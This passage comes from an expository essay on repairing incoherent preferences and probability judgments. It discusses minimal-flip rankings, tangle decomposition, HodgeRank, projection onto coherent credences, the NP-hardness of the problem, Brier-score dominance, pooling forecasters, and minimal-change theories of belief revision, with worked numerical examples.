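If an agent is already coherent, its preferences contain no cycles, so the method removes nothing and keeps them all. The half-keeping method doesn't guarantee this, since it can accept an arbitrary ranking that keeps 60% of a coherent agent's preferences and flips the other 40%.

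### Ordering the tangles first

A tangle is a group of options in which each can be reached from every other by following preferences, and to which no more options can be added. An option that belongs to no cycle is a tangle by itself. Every cycle lies within a single tangle, because each option on a cycle can be reached from every other. Preferences between options in different tangles are therefore not part of any incoherence, and the agent can keep all of them.

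To do so, it first finds the tangles, which standard methods can do in time proportional to the number of options plus the number of preferences. It then treats each tangle as a single item and ranks the tangles by topological sort. This always works because any tangles that formed a cycle would have been a single tangle. Finally, it ranks the options within each tangle.

Suppose an agent has six options. It prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P, and likewise X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. It also prefers each of P, Q and R to each of X, Y and Z. That makes fifteen preferences, three in each cycle and nine between the two groups. The agent ranks P, Q and R above X, Y and Z, which keeps all nine preferences between the groups. Any order of the three options in a cycle reverses one or two of the cycle's preferences, so even if the agent orders each group arbitrarily, it reverses between two and four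 preferences in all. A random order of the six options would reverse 7.5 on average.

An agent can start with the tangles and still find a minimal repair. Rearranging any ranking so that the tangles come in the right order, while keeping the order within each tangle, removes every flip between tangles and leaves the flips within them unchanged. So a ranking that flips a preference between tangles can't be minimal. Kawashima and Sukegawa trace this property to work on voting, where it is called the extended Condorcet criterion. They show that a version of it also holds when the ranking may contain ties. The criterion generalises the older principle that a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head should come first.

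Splitting the problem can also save a lot of work. The exact method takes about 16 billion extensions for thirty options in a single tangle, but only 15,360 if the options fall into three tangles of ten (5,120 for each).

This method saves work only when there are several tangles. The five-option example has just one, because its longest cycle passes through all five options. Complete preferences chosen at random also tend to form a single tangle, as about half of the possible patterns with five options do and about 96% of those with ten. The method helps much more when an agent's preferences are mostly orderly, with a few local conflicts.

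### Scoring the options

Another fast approach gives each option a score and ranks the options from highest to lowest. HodgeRank, which Xiaoye Jiang, Lek-Heng Lim, Yuan Yao and Yinyu Ye introduced, chooses the scores by least squares. In its simplest form, it aims for a gap of exactly one point between the two options in each preference, with the preferred option ahead. Cyclic preferences make this impossible, so it minimises the sum of the squared errors. If the agent prefers option i to option j, the error is

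(score of i − score of j) − 1.

The best scores satisfy a set of linear equations, one for each option. Standard methods can solve these equations in a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of options. The equations fix the scores only up to a constant, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the gaps between them unchanged. The scores are therefore usually chosen to sum to zero.

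When the agent compares every pair, there is a simple formula. An option's score is the number of options the agent prefers it to, minus the number it prefers to that option, divided by the total number of options:

| Option | Wins | Losses | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 3 | −0.4 |
| E | 1 | 3 | −0.4 |

A and B tie on wins, as do D and E. If the agent breaks the ties by its original preferences, it ranks A above B and D above E, which is the minimal repair and takes one flip. If it breaks both ties the other way, it gets B, A, C, E, D, which takes three flips. Don Coppersmith, Lisa Fleischer and Atri Rudra proved in 2006 that, for complete preferences, ordering options by number of wins never takes more than five times the minimum number of flips, however the agent breaks ties.

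When the agent compares every pair, scores also put the tangles in the right order. In the six-option example, P, Q and R each score 0.5, and X, Y and Z each score −0.5, so the first group ranks above the second, but the options within each group are tied. An agent that needs a total order must still break those ties some other way.

When some pairs are uncompared, however, least squares can reverse a preference that was not part of any cycle. Suppose an agent prefers U to V. It also has four pairs of lesser options, and in each pair it prefers V to the first, the first to the second, and U to the second. These thirteen preferences are coherent, because the agent can satisfy them all by ranking U first, then V, then the first option of each pair, then the second options. But V is two steps above each second option, by way of the first, while U is compared with each second option directly,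 as one step above it. To reduce the total error across all four pairs, least squares puts V above U by a seventh of a point. Ranking by score therefore reverses the agent's preference for U over V.

Atkinson and colleagues treat a cycle as a collective tie. They argue that if every vote for an option in a cycle is balanced by a vote against it, there is no principled reason to rank any of the options above the others. Their algorithm removes whole cycles of votes so that the total number of votes removed is as large as possible. It uses the remaining votes as a partial order, a ranking that may leave some pairs undecided. If several removals are equally large, it chooses one that leaves as many distinct preferences as possible, and this always leads to the same partial order.

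In the five-option example, every cycle needs the preference "E over A", so the algorithm can remove only one cycle. It removes the longest, which runs through all five options and contains half of the agent's preferences. The other five preferences put A above C and D, B above D and E, and C above E, so A is also above E. They don't settle the order of A and B, B and C, C and D, or D and E. The agent can fill these gaps by topological sort, but the result might be B, A, D, C, E, which flips three of the original preferences.

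Atkinson and colleagues found a close mathematical connection between this method, which removes as many votes as possible, and Kemeny's, which removes as few as possible. Kemeny's method gives the same penalty to every vote that the ranking contradicts. If the penalty instead grows with the gap between the two options' scores, the problem becomes a linear programme, which computers can solve in polynomial time. Finding the largest removable set of cycles is the dual of that programme, so the two have the same optimal value and a solution to one helps to solve the other.

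The problem also becomes easy if the agent cares about the worst-treated option instead of the total number of flips. The worst-treated option is the one with the most options ranked above it that the agent originally put below it. Borsik and Madarasi show that a polynomial-time method can minimize that number. One such method fills the ranking from the bottom, always choosing the remaining option with the fewest wins against the others that remain.

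For the five-option agent, the smallest possible worst count is one. The agent can start by placing either D or E last, since each has one win. If it places E last, it reaches the minimal repair, which flips one preference. If it places D last and C just above it, the remaining options A, B and E form a cycle, and the agent ends up flipping three preferences. Each flip counts against a different option, so the worst count is still one.

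## How hard is it to find the closest coherent probabilities?

An agent can quickly check whether its preferences contain a cycle, but checking whether its credences are coherent is NP-hard. The closest coherent credences still have a simple geometric description. By a suitable measure, they are also more accurate than the original credences whatever turns out to be true, a guarantee that has no counterpart for rankings.

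### The shape of the coherent credences

An agent's credences in three claims correspond to a point in a cube, with one axis for each claim. In the two-event example, the credences in R, W and "R and W" give the point (0.3, 0.8, 0.5). Each possible world also has a point, with a 1 for every true claim and a 0 for every false one, so the warm, dry world is (0, 1, 0).

The credences that a probability measure produces are a weighted average of the worlds' points, so the coherent credences are exactly the possible weighted averages of those points. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) credit this result to de Finetti in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. Here the coherent credences fill a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces and a world at each corner. With more claims, they fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the whole straight line between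 any two of its points.

Each face of the tetrahedron corresponds to a rule. The credence in "R and W" can't be higher than the credence in R, or higher than the credence in W. It can't be negative, and it can't be lower than the sum of the credences in R and W, minus 1. Hess and Levine characterise the faces for any set of events.

A minimal repair by squared distance moves the agent to the nearest point of the polytope, called the projection. The point (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) breaks only the rule that "R and W" can't be more probable than R, since 0.5 is higher than 0.3. To close the gap of 0.2, the agent can raise R by a and lower "R and W" by 0.2 − a, which moves it a squared distance of a² + (0.2 − a)². This is smallest when a is 0.1, so the closest coherent credences are (0.4, 0.8, 0.4), at a squared distance of 0.02. They put weights of 0.4 on warm and rainy, 0.4 on warm and dry, 0.2 on cold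 and dry, and 0 on cold and rainy.

### How the measure changes the answer

Squared distance picks out a single closest point. If two coherent points were equally near, the point halfway between them would be nearer than either, and it would also be coherent because the polytope is convex. Hess and Levine prove a uniqueness theorem, as do Predd and colleagues. The argument works for any measure if at least one coherent point is at a finite distance and the measure is strictly convex, meaning that the distance to the halfway point is always less than the average of the distances to the two ends.

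Adding up the sizes of the changes without squaring them fails the first condition. In the two-event example, R and "R and W" could both be given any shared probability from 0.3 to 0.5, and the total change would be 0.2. The advantage of this measure is that finding a closest point becomes a linear programme, at least when the agent can list the worlds. Nau's *Coherent Assessment of Subjective Probability* discusses linear programming as a way to detect and repair incoherence.

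The binary Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can fail the second condition. If q is the original credence in a claim and p the repaired one, the divergence for that claim is

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This version averages the logarithms using the repaired credences as weights. Exchanging p and q gives a second version, which uses the original credences as weights. If the agent starts out certain of a claim, the first version puts every lower credence infinitely far away, so an agent that is certain of both a claim and its negation is infinitely far from every coherent point. Under the second version, that agent's closest repair is 0.5 for each.

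The two directions can also disagree when all the distances are finite. In the two-event example the disagreement is tiny. Averaging by the original credences moves R and "R and W" to 0.4, as squared distance does, and averaging by the repaired credences moves them to about 0.396. A football match with three possible results separates the measures more clearly. Suppose an agent's credences are 0.5 in a home win, 0.1 in a draw and 0.1 in an away win, which add up to only 0.7:

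| Measure | Home win | Draw | Away win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Binary KL, averaged by original credences | 0.631 | 0.185 | 0.185 |
| Binary KL, averaged by repaired credences | 0.654 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| Generalised KL | 0.714 | 0.143 | 0.143 |

Pettigrew (2018), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, studies the measures in the top and bottom rows. Generalised KL scores each credence on its own, without also scoring its complement. When the claims are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility, squared distance adds the same amount to each credence, while generalised KL multiplies each by the same factor. (If the credences add up to more than 1, adding the same negative amount could push one below zero, and the closest repair then leaves that one at zero.)

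One of Pettigrew's examples is an influenza expert, Amira, who has credence 0.5 that the next pandemic will come in 2019 and 0.1 that it won't. Minimising squared distance changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, while minimising generalised KL divergence changes them to 0.83 and 0.17. Someone deciding how to fund medical research might well choose differently at 70% than at 83%.

Pettigrew links the choice of measure to the choice of how to pool several people's opinions. Suppose a second expert, Benito, has credences of 0.2 and 0.6. If we average the two experts' credences and then repair the result, both measures give 0.5. If we repair each expert's credences first and then average, squared distance still gives 0.5, but generalised KL gives 0.54. The order never matters when squared distance is used with ordinary averages, or generalised KL with geometric ones. Pettigrew thinks someone who already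 has a reason to prefer one kind of average can use it to support the matching measure, but he doesn't take the result to show that either measure is right.

### Why finding the closest point is NP-hard

In the proof, an agent has credence 1 in a single logical formula. If the formula is satisfiable, that credence is coherent, so its distance to the nearest coherent credence is 0. If the formula is unsatisfiable, it is false in every world, so the only coherent credence is 0 and the squared distance is 1.

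Estimating the distance with an error of less than a half is therefore NP-hard, because the estimate would show whether the formula is satisfiable. Approximating the distance to within a fixed factor is also NP-hard, because the estimate must be 0 when the true distance is 0, so it would still distinguish 0 from 1.

The problem stays hard even if the agent sticks to short claims. Deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours, so that no two neighbouring countries match, is also NP-hard, and it can be restated as a question about whether an agent's credences are coherent. For each country, the agent has credence 1/3 in each of the basic claims "it is red", "it is green" and "it is blue". It has credence 0 that any country has two colours at once, and credence 0 that any two neighbours are both red, both green or both blue. None of these claims combines more than two basic ones.

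If the map has a valid colouring, these credences are coherent, because the agent can give a weight of 1/6 to that colouring and to each of the five others made by swapping its colours around. Conversely, if the credences are coherent, some probability measure produces them. The three colours of any country have probabilities that add up to 1 and never occur together, so every world with positive weight gives each country exactly one colour. No such world gives two neighbours the same colour, so each of these worlds is a valid colouring. Checking the credences for coherence is therefore as hard as colouring the map.

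The difficulty comes from the number of worlds. An agent that can list them all can treat each world's weight as an unknown, require the weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, and minimise the squared distance. This is a convex quadratic programme, which computers can solve in time polynomial in the length of the list. The football match needs three weights. Ten unrelated basic claims need 1,024, which is still easy, but thirty need more than a billion.

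### Why the closest repair is more accurate

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a credence once the truth is known. The Brier score, the usual choice, squares the difference between the credence and 1 if the claim is true, or 0 if it is false. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that an agent always expects the lowest penalty from reporting its actual credence. Predd and colleagues give the example of someone with credence 0.6, whose expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. If the penalty were the difference without squaring, the person would expect a lower penalty from exaggerating, with 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and 0.47 for reporting 0.65.

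Their theorem covers every continuous proper scoring rule, with penalties summed over a finite list of claims. If an agent's credences are incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible world. If they are coherent, no other set does at least as well in every world. De Finetti had proved this for squared error.

The proof shows that the closest repair is one of the better sets, as long as the distance matches the scoring rule. The Brier score matches squared distance. The logarithmic score, which penalises an agent by minus the logarithm of the credence it gave to what happened, matches binary KL divergence with the repaired credences as the weights in the average.

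Here are the total Brier penalties in the two-event example, with the uniform measure included as an arbitrary repair:

| World | Original (0.3, 0.8, 0.5) | Closest repair (0.4, 0.8, 0.4) | Uniform measure (0.5, 0.5, 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and rainy | 0.78 | 0.76 | 1.0625 |
| Cold and rainy | 1.38 | 1.16 | 0.5625 |
| Warm and dry | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.5625 |
| Cold and dry | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.5625 |

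The closest repair beats the original in every row. The uniform measure does much better than either if it turns out cold, but worse if it turns out warm, which the agent had thought 80% likely. Coherence alone therefore doesn't make an agent more accurate.

Moving to the closest coherent credences lowers the penalty in every world. The penalty in a world is the squared distance from the credences to that world's corner of the polytope. At the projection, the lines to the original point and to any corner form an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the original point to any corner is then at least the squared distance from the projection to that corner plus the squared length of the move. The agent moved a squared distance of 0.02, so its penalty falls by at least 0.02 in every world. It falls by more in the cold and rainy world, because that world's corner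 is not on the face where the projection lands.

Other repairs can also lower the penalty in every world. Moving R and "R and W" to 0.41 does, though the reduction in the warm and dry world is less than 0.004. Only the closest repair guarantees a reduction of 0.02. Any other repair's average reduction, weighting the worlds by the weights that produce the closest repair, is 0.02 minus the squared distance between the two repairs, so its reduction must be less than 0.02 in at least one world.

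The guarantee can fail when the distance measure doesn't match the scoring rule. If the pandemic doesn't come in 2019, Amira's original credences of 0.5 and 0.1 get a Brier penalty of 1.06. The squared-distance repair lowers that to 0.98, but the generalised KL repair raises it to 1.39, so by the Brier score that repair leaves her worse off. Someone who uses the theorem to defend a particular repair must therefore also defend the scoring rule behind it.

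*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the theorem, reporting that the accuracy argument for coherence holds under much weaker assumptions than adding up a separate score for each claim. Kelley (2020), in *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets*, shows that with infinitely many claims, even coherent credences can have an alternative that scores better whatever the truth is. Suppose an agent considers an unknown whole number and, for every N from 0 upwards, has credence 1/√(N + 1) that the number is at least N. These credences are coherent, but their total Brier penalty is infinite whatever the number is. Becoming certain of any one number, even the wrong one, would make the penalty finite, because the agent would then be mistaken about only finitely many claims.

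### One person's conflicting judgments

*On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments* (Lindley, Tversky and Brown, 1978) justifies least squares differently. It quotes the statistician Leonard Savage, who complained that probability theory can reveal an inconsistency but doesn't determine which of the many ways of removing it to use. Savage observed that people give up opinions they are unsure of to keep the ones they are sure of, but he knew of no way to make "sure" precise.

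Lindley and colleagues compare a person with incoherent probabilities to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit the laws of geometry. In what they call the internal approach, the person has coherent underlying probabilities but makes errors in stating them. If the errors are independent and equally large, the best estimate of the underlying probabilities is roughly the coherent set closest to the stated ones by squared distance.

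In the main example, a man gave probabilities for five possible causes of his own death: cancer, heart disease, stroke, other natural causes, and unnatural causes. They added up to only 0.83, perhaps because the subject was unpleasant. Least squares raised each one by 0.034. Minimizing distance in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a probability p, instead raised them by 0.01 to 0.06, with the largest increases for the probabilities nearest a half.

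They also asked the man to give a range for each probability and used its width to measure how unsure he was. The repair then moves each probability in proportion to the square of its uncertainty. Suppose the agent in the two-event example is twice as unsure about "R and W" as about R. The probability of "R and W" should then move four times as far as the probability of R, so they meet at 0.34 instead of 0.4. This gives Savage's "sure" and "unsure" a numerical meaning, as long as people can report their uncertainty reliably.

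If the errors are independent, a reconciled judgment can be better than any of the judgments behind it. In one of their examples, someone puts the probability of an energy crisis within ten years at 0.7 directly, but also at 0.5 if new solar technology arrives and 0.8 if it doesn't, with an even chance of each. The conditional judgments imply 0.65. Averaging them partly cancels their errors, so this figure is more precise and gets twice the weight of the direct judgment. The reconciled value is 0.67, with three times the precision of any single judgment. They caution that the same considerations usually lie behind several answers, which makes the gain much smaller.

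Conditional probabilities also make the coherent set curved. A forecaster might say there is a 0.4 chance of rain today, a 0.8 chance of rain tomorrow if it rains today, and a 0.2 chance of rain on both days. Coherence requires the last number to be the product of the first two, 0.32. Because of this product rule, the halfway point between two coherent sets of judgments may be incoherent, and the simple proof that there is only one closest point no longer applies. Lindley and colleagues handle such cases with approximations.

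In the external approach of Lindley and colleagues, an observer treats the person's stated probabilities as evidence, much as a doctor treats a test result. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.3 to its negation. The internal approach reconciles these to 0.65 for the claim. An observer who starts at even odds, and knows how the person's stated probabilities tend to differ between true and false claims, might reach 0.77. The drawback is that this knowledge may be hard to get, as Lindley and colleagues admit.

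The internal approach assumes that there are coherent probabilities to recover. Pettigrew instead assumes that Amira and Benito really are incoherent and have not just reported their credences badly. On that assumption, there are no underlying coherent probabilities for least squares to estimate, so the case for using it must be either that it changes the credences little or that it makes the agent more accurate.

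### Pooling a panel of forecasters

The same mathematics can combine forecasts from many people. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, consider experts who assess different but overlapping sets of events. Their coherent approximation principle is to pool the forecasts and look for the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from them.

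An example shows why a simple average is not enough:

| Claim | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average | Closest coherent set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0.75 | 0.60 | no answer | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| q | 0.20 | no answer | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| p and q | no answer | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Each person's answers are coherent, but the averages are not, because the average probability of "p and q" is higher than that of q. The forecasts in this example come from *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues. When everyone is coherent and answers the same questions, the principle gives the ordinary average. How best to pool the judgments of people who assess different claims remains disputed. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, examines four proposals and argues that none of them works.

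Finding the closest coherent probabilities exactly is NP-hard in general. Osherson and Vardi used simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and becomes less likely to accept bad ones as it runs. It still took hours on panels of reasonable size.

### Repairing a few claims at a time

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues replaced that search with alternating projection. The agent divides its claims into small overlapping groups, such as a conjunction and its two parts. It replaces the credences in one group with the closest coherent set, does the same for the next group, and keeps cycling through the groups until nothing changes. Each step is very quick because it involves at most three claims.

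Suppose the agent in the two-event example also has credence 0.9 in C, that it will be cloudy, and 0.6 in "R and C". R belongs to two groups, one with W and one with C:

| Step | R | R and W | R and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Repair the group with W | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Repair the group with C | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Both groups are now coherent, so the method stops. W and C have kept their credences of 0.8 and 0.9. The result is coherent overall, but it is not the closest repair. Its squared distance from the original credences is 0.06, whereas setting all three credences in the table to about 0.467 would have given only 0.047. The result also depends on which group the agent repairs first. If the agent had begun with the group that contains C, R would have ended at 0.475.

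The general convergence theorem that Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues cite guarantees only that the method converges to credences that are coherent within every group. It guarantees the closest such credences only when each group's rules are equations with no inequalities. Dykstra's algorithm, a variant of the method, converges to the closest coherent credences by undoing each group's previous correction before making a new one.

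A more serious weakness is that credences can be coherent within every group and still incoherent as a whole. Suppose an agent gives each of three horses a credence of 0.5 of winning a race, and gives a credence of 0 to any two tying for first. The credences about any two horses are coherent. But with no credence in ties, the three credences of winning can add up to at most 1, and here they add up to 1.5. If each group contained only two horses and their dead heat, alternating projection would leave these credences unchanged.

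A bookmaker could still exploit the agent. The agent will pay $1.50 for three tickets that each pay a dollar if a given horse wins. It will also give away tickets that each pay a dollar if a given pair finishes in a dead heat, because it considers them worthless. If one horse wins, the agent collects a dollar. If two tie, it collects two dollars and pays out one. It loses at least 50 cents in every case. The closest coherent credences are 5/12 for each horse and 1/12 for each dead heat, a squared distance of about 0.04 from the agent's own.

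Larger groups catch more of these conflicts but take longer to repair. One group containing every claim would bring back the original NP-hard problem.

No step of the method makes the agent less accurate by the Brier score, even when the result is incoherent. Every possible world satisfies the rules within each group, so the argument from Pythagoras applies to each step separately. The agent can therefore stop at any point and be at least as accurate as when it started, whatever turns out to be true.

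### Tests on human forecasters

People's forecasts usually need some repair. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked undergraduates for the chances of various weather events. None of the students gave coherent answers, but there were coherent probabilities close to their answers.

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues tested alternating projection on five existing sets of forecasts. Each forecaster had judged ten basic events and 24 combinations of two, such as "p and not q" or "p or q". The researchers knew what had actually happened, so they could score every forecast. The table gives the average Brier penalty per forecast, where lower is better:

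| Forecasters and subject | People | Original | Each person repaired | Simple average | Panel repaired together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, share prices | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Students, economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball fans, one game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball fans, another game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
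| Houston homeowners, house prices and pollution | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's forecasts separately lowered the average penalty by between 9% and 19%. The theorem had already guaranteed that the penalty could not rise, so what the experiment adds is the size of the reduction. The reduction is useful, but even after individual repair, the MBA students and the homeowners had a higher average penalty than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 0.5 to every question.

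The researchers also used a measure that the theorem doesn't cover, the average forecast for events that happened minus the average for events that didn't. Individual repair improved it in all five sets, and for the homeowners it rose from 0.129 to 0.210. So the benefit doesn't depend entirely on scoring forecasts with the same squared distance used to repair them. But by this measure, repairing the whole panel together did slightly worse than individual repair in four of the five sets.

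The method was also fast, pooling the largest set (1,598 forecasts built from 30 basic events) in about ten seconds on a 1 GHz computer, compared with several hours for simulated annealing. Working in small groups lost little accuracy. When the researchers repaired each MBA student's forecasts separately, the average penalty was 0.273, against 0.272 for the exact closest repair. They could calculate the exact repair because each student had judged only ten basic events, which make 1,024 worlds.

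Later researchers, including Christopher Karvetski and David Mandel, also used incoherence to decide whom to trust, giving more weight to forecasters whose judgments needed less repair. The dominance theorem doesn't guarantee that this will help, because it compares a person's forecasts with a repaired version of the same forecasts, not with somebody else's. Coherence weighting works only if people who are careful about consistency also tend to know more about the subject. A forecaster who picked one possible world at random and became certain of it would need no repair and get the greatest weight.

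## Is the closest repair also the most faithful one?

The closest repair is a good guess at the faithful one when an agent has a stable ranking and has made a few independent mistakes, but a poor guess when some preferences matter far more than others or the agent never had a single ranking. Even when the agent has a stable ranking and has made few mistakes, several repairs may be tied for closest. Most people are willing to revise their preference cycles when experimenters show them, but there is little sign that they try to change as few choices as possible.

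### The case for changing little

The philosopher W. V. Quine gave the idea its best-known name, the maxim of minimum mutilation. When a prediction fails, at least one of the beliefs behind it must be false, but the failure doesn't show which one. Quine thought scientists sensibly choose the revision that disturbs the rest of their beliefs least, so they doubt a thermometer before arithmetic. Pettigrew borrows the phrase for moving incoherent credences to the closest coherent ones.

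In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman defended conservatism by appealing to the limits of memory. People rarely remember why they came to believe something, and if they gave up every belief whose grounds they had forgotten, they would have few left. Harman concluded that a person may keep a belief until they have a special reason to doubt it, and should then change no more than necessary. The argument also applies to preferences. Someone who always avoids a certain road may have forgotten the near miss that made them start, and an arbitrary repair would discard what they learned from it.

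In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson turned similar ideas into a formal theory, now known as AGM after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences that includes everything those sentences imply. If new information is compatible with the set, the agent adds it and gives nothing up. If not, the agent first removes enough old beliefs that the rest are consistent with the new information.

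Sven Ove Hansson extended this approach to preferences in *Changes in Preference* (1995). Suppose a diner ranks Thai food above Italian and Italian above Greek, and then comes to prefer Greek to Thai. Moving Greek to the top reverses two of the old preferences, and so does moving Thai to the bottom. Greek should move if the diner has just had a superb Greek meal, but Thai should move if a Thai meal made them ill. Hansson's model therefore lets the agent specify which options to move first.

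There is also a statistical argument, which goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's work on voting in the eighteenth century. Suppose an agent has a true ranking but gets each pairwise preference wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others, where p is below one half. If a candidate ranking disagrees with k of the agent's m preferences, the probability that it would have produced exactly those preferences is

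pᵏ(1 − p)ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

This probability is largest when k is smallest, so the ranking with the fewest flips is also the most likely explanation of what the agent reports. For the five-option agent, with p at 10%, the one-flip ranking A, B, C, D, E is 81 times as likely to have produced the ten preferences as any ranking that needs three flips. This is a strong argument for minimal repair if a true ranking exists, errors are independent, and no preference is more reliable than another.

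### When several repairs are equally close

Each of the coffee drinker's three minimal repairs puts a different cup first:

| Ranking | Preference it flips |
|---|---|
| One, two, three | Three over one |
| Two, three, one | One over two |
| Three, one, two | Two over three |

If all three cups are available, the choice of repair determines which one the drinker picks. Each separate cycle also triples the number of tied minimal repairs, so an agent with ten such cycles has 3¹⁰, or 59,049.

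One response is to keep only what all the minimal repairs agree on, much as AGM does with beliefs. This works fairly well for the agent with two cycles (P, Q, R and X, Y, Z), because all nine of its minimal repairs rank P, Q and R above X, Y and Z. But each of the coffee drinker's three preferences is flipped in one of the repairs, so the drinker would be left with no preferences, which is coherent but doesn't help in choosing a cup.

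A better response is that real agents usually have more information than a bare list of preferences. The diner's reason for the change of taste broke a tie that the rankings alone could not. Strength of preference can also break ties, as can the number of times the agent has chosen each way. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, weight choices by how often they occur and prove that ties then almost never arise. This usually removes the ambiguity, but the result can still be arbitrary. If the drinker has followed the three preferences on 34, 33 and 33 mornings out of a hundred, two rankings still tie for closest, and a difference of one morning could leave one closest ranking or three.

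### Not every preference matters equally

The five-option agent has only one minimal repair, which flips "E over A". Suppose, though, that this preference is a moral conviction and the other nine are matters of taste. Flips can be given weights to reflect that. If the agent keeps E above A, it must flip at least three other preferences, because there are three separate chains leading from A down to E, through B, C and D. So once "E over A" has more than three times the weight of each other preference, the closest repair keeps it. There are then four equally good rankings:

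| Ranking | Preferences it flips |
|---|---|
| E, A, B, C, D | B over E, C over E, D over E |
| B, E, A, C, D | A over B, C over E, D over E |
| B, C, E, A, D | A over B, A over C, D over E |
| B, C, D, E, A | A over B, A over C, A over D |

The unweighted repair was unique and put A first. With the weights, four repairs tie for closest, and none of them puts A first.

The statistical argument suggests weighting each preference by its reliability, so that a preference with probability p of being a mistake gets weight ln((1 − p)/p). Suppose "E over A" has a 1% chance of being a mistake and the others have a 20% chance each. The weights are then about 4.6 for "E over A" and 1.4 for each of the others, so flipping three of the others gives a lower total than flipping "E over A" alone. Each ranking in the table is therefore about one and a half times as likely as A, B, C, D, E. But a preference's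 reliability doesn't measure its importance, since a person can be quite sure of preferring blue to green and much less sure about the more important question of where to be buried.

Apesteguia and Ballester's swaps index takes its weights from behaviour. For each choice, it counts the options in the menu that a candidate ranking places above the chosen one. The closest ranking is the one with the lowest average count over all the choices. Choosing the worst of five options counts as four swaps, and choosing the second best counts as one. An older index by Martijn Houtman and J. A. H. Maks counts only how many choices would have to be discarded, so either choice counts as one. When every menu has two options, the swaps index is the share of choices that the ranking contradicts, so minimising it is as hard as minimising Kemeny's total in the voting problem.

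One of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, with numbers and dishes filled in, brings out what the index values. A diner makes a hundred choices:

| Menu | Choice | Times |
|---|---|---|
| Soup, pasta | Soup | 45 |
| Pasta, salad | Pasta | 45 |
| Soup, pasta, salad | Pasta | 5 |
| Soup, salad | Salad | 5 |

The ranking soup, pasta, salad needs one swap for each of the last ten choices, an average of 0.1. Every other ranking puts pasta above soup or salad above pasta, so it averages at least 0.45. Yet the diner has never taken soup when salad was available, which is enough to rank salad above soup under a rule that Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed. The index instead ranks soup above salad, based on ninety choices that bear on the question indirectly and against the five that bear on it directly. This is sensible if those five were slips, but if the diner really does prefer salad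 to soup, the closest repair has got wrong the one comparison it had to infer.

Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the index recovers the true ranking if, for any two options, the agent chooses the better one more often than the worse one, counting all the menus that contain both. Any wrong ranking has two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them affects only the choices of one of the two from menus that contain both, and because the agent chooses the better one more often, the average goes down. Repeating this leads to the true ranking.

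The condition holds if people misjudge each option's value by independent random amounts, or occasionally pick an option by accident. It can fail if they overlook options. For example, a shopper who seldom looks at the bottom shelf will seldom buy the best jam if the shop keeps it there. Lu and Netzer extended the index to ordinary consumer spending and also found that the corresponding condition holds in some models of imperfect choice and fails in others.

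A more basic problem is that frequency can be a poor measure of importance. People choose lunch every day and a surgeon perhaps once in their lives, so weighting by frequency would make a month of lunches count for more than the surgeon. An agent can avoid this by stating its own weights, much as Lindley, Tversky and Brown asked their subject how unsure he was of each probability. But it then has to trust its judgments of importance more than the preferences it is repairing.

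### Do theories of belief revision follow minimal change?

Hans Rott argued in *Two Dogmas of Belief Revision* (2000) that theories such as AGM don't follow a principle of minimal change, and shouldn't. Keeping as many old beliefs as possible can lead to unjustified new ones. For example, someone believes that a shop is open and has no view about the weather in Lima. This belief implies two weaker claims: "the shop is open or it is raining in Lima", and "the shop is open or it is dry in Lima". Then they learn that the shop is closed. They can't keep both weaker claims, which would now imply that Lima is both wet and dry, but they can keep one, and minimal change would require them to. If they keep the claim about rain, they must conclude that it is raining in Lima, even though they have learned nothing about the weather there.

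Alchourrón and Makinson had already proved that any agent that always saves as many of its beliefs as it can will, after learning something that contradicts them, have an opinion on every question its language can express. AGM avoids this by letting the agent keep only the beliefs shared by several of the largest sets it could save. The person in the example can therefore drop both claims about Lima, which is the sensible result even though it is not the smallest change.

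Comparing revisions belief by belief doesn't help either, if added beliefs count as changes along with lost ones. Suppose a person believes that the shop is open and that it is raining, and then learns that the shop is closed. On this comparison, keeping the belief about rain is not a smaller change than dropping it for no reason, although it seems to be. Dropping it loses a belief, but keeping it adds one, "the shop is closed and it is raining", so neither set of changes contains the other. The same is true of any two different revisions in response to information that contradicts an old belief, so every such revision counts as minimal.

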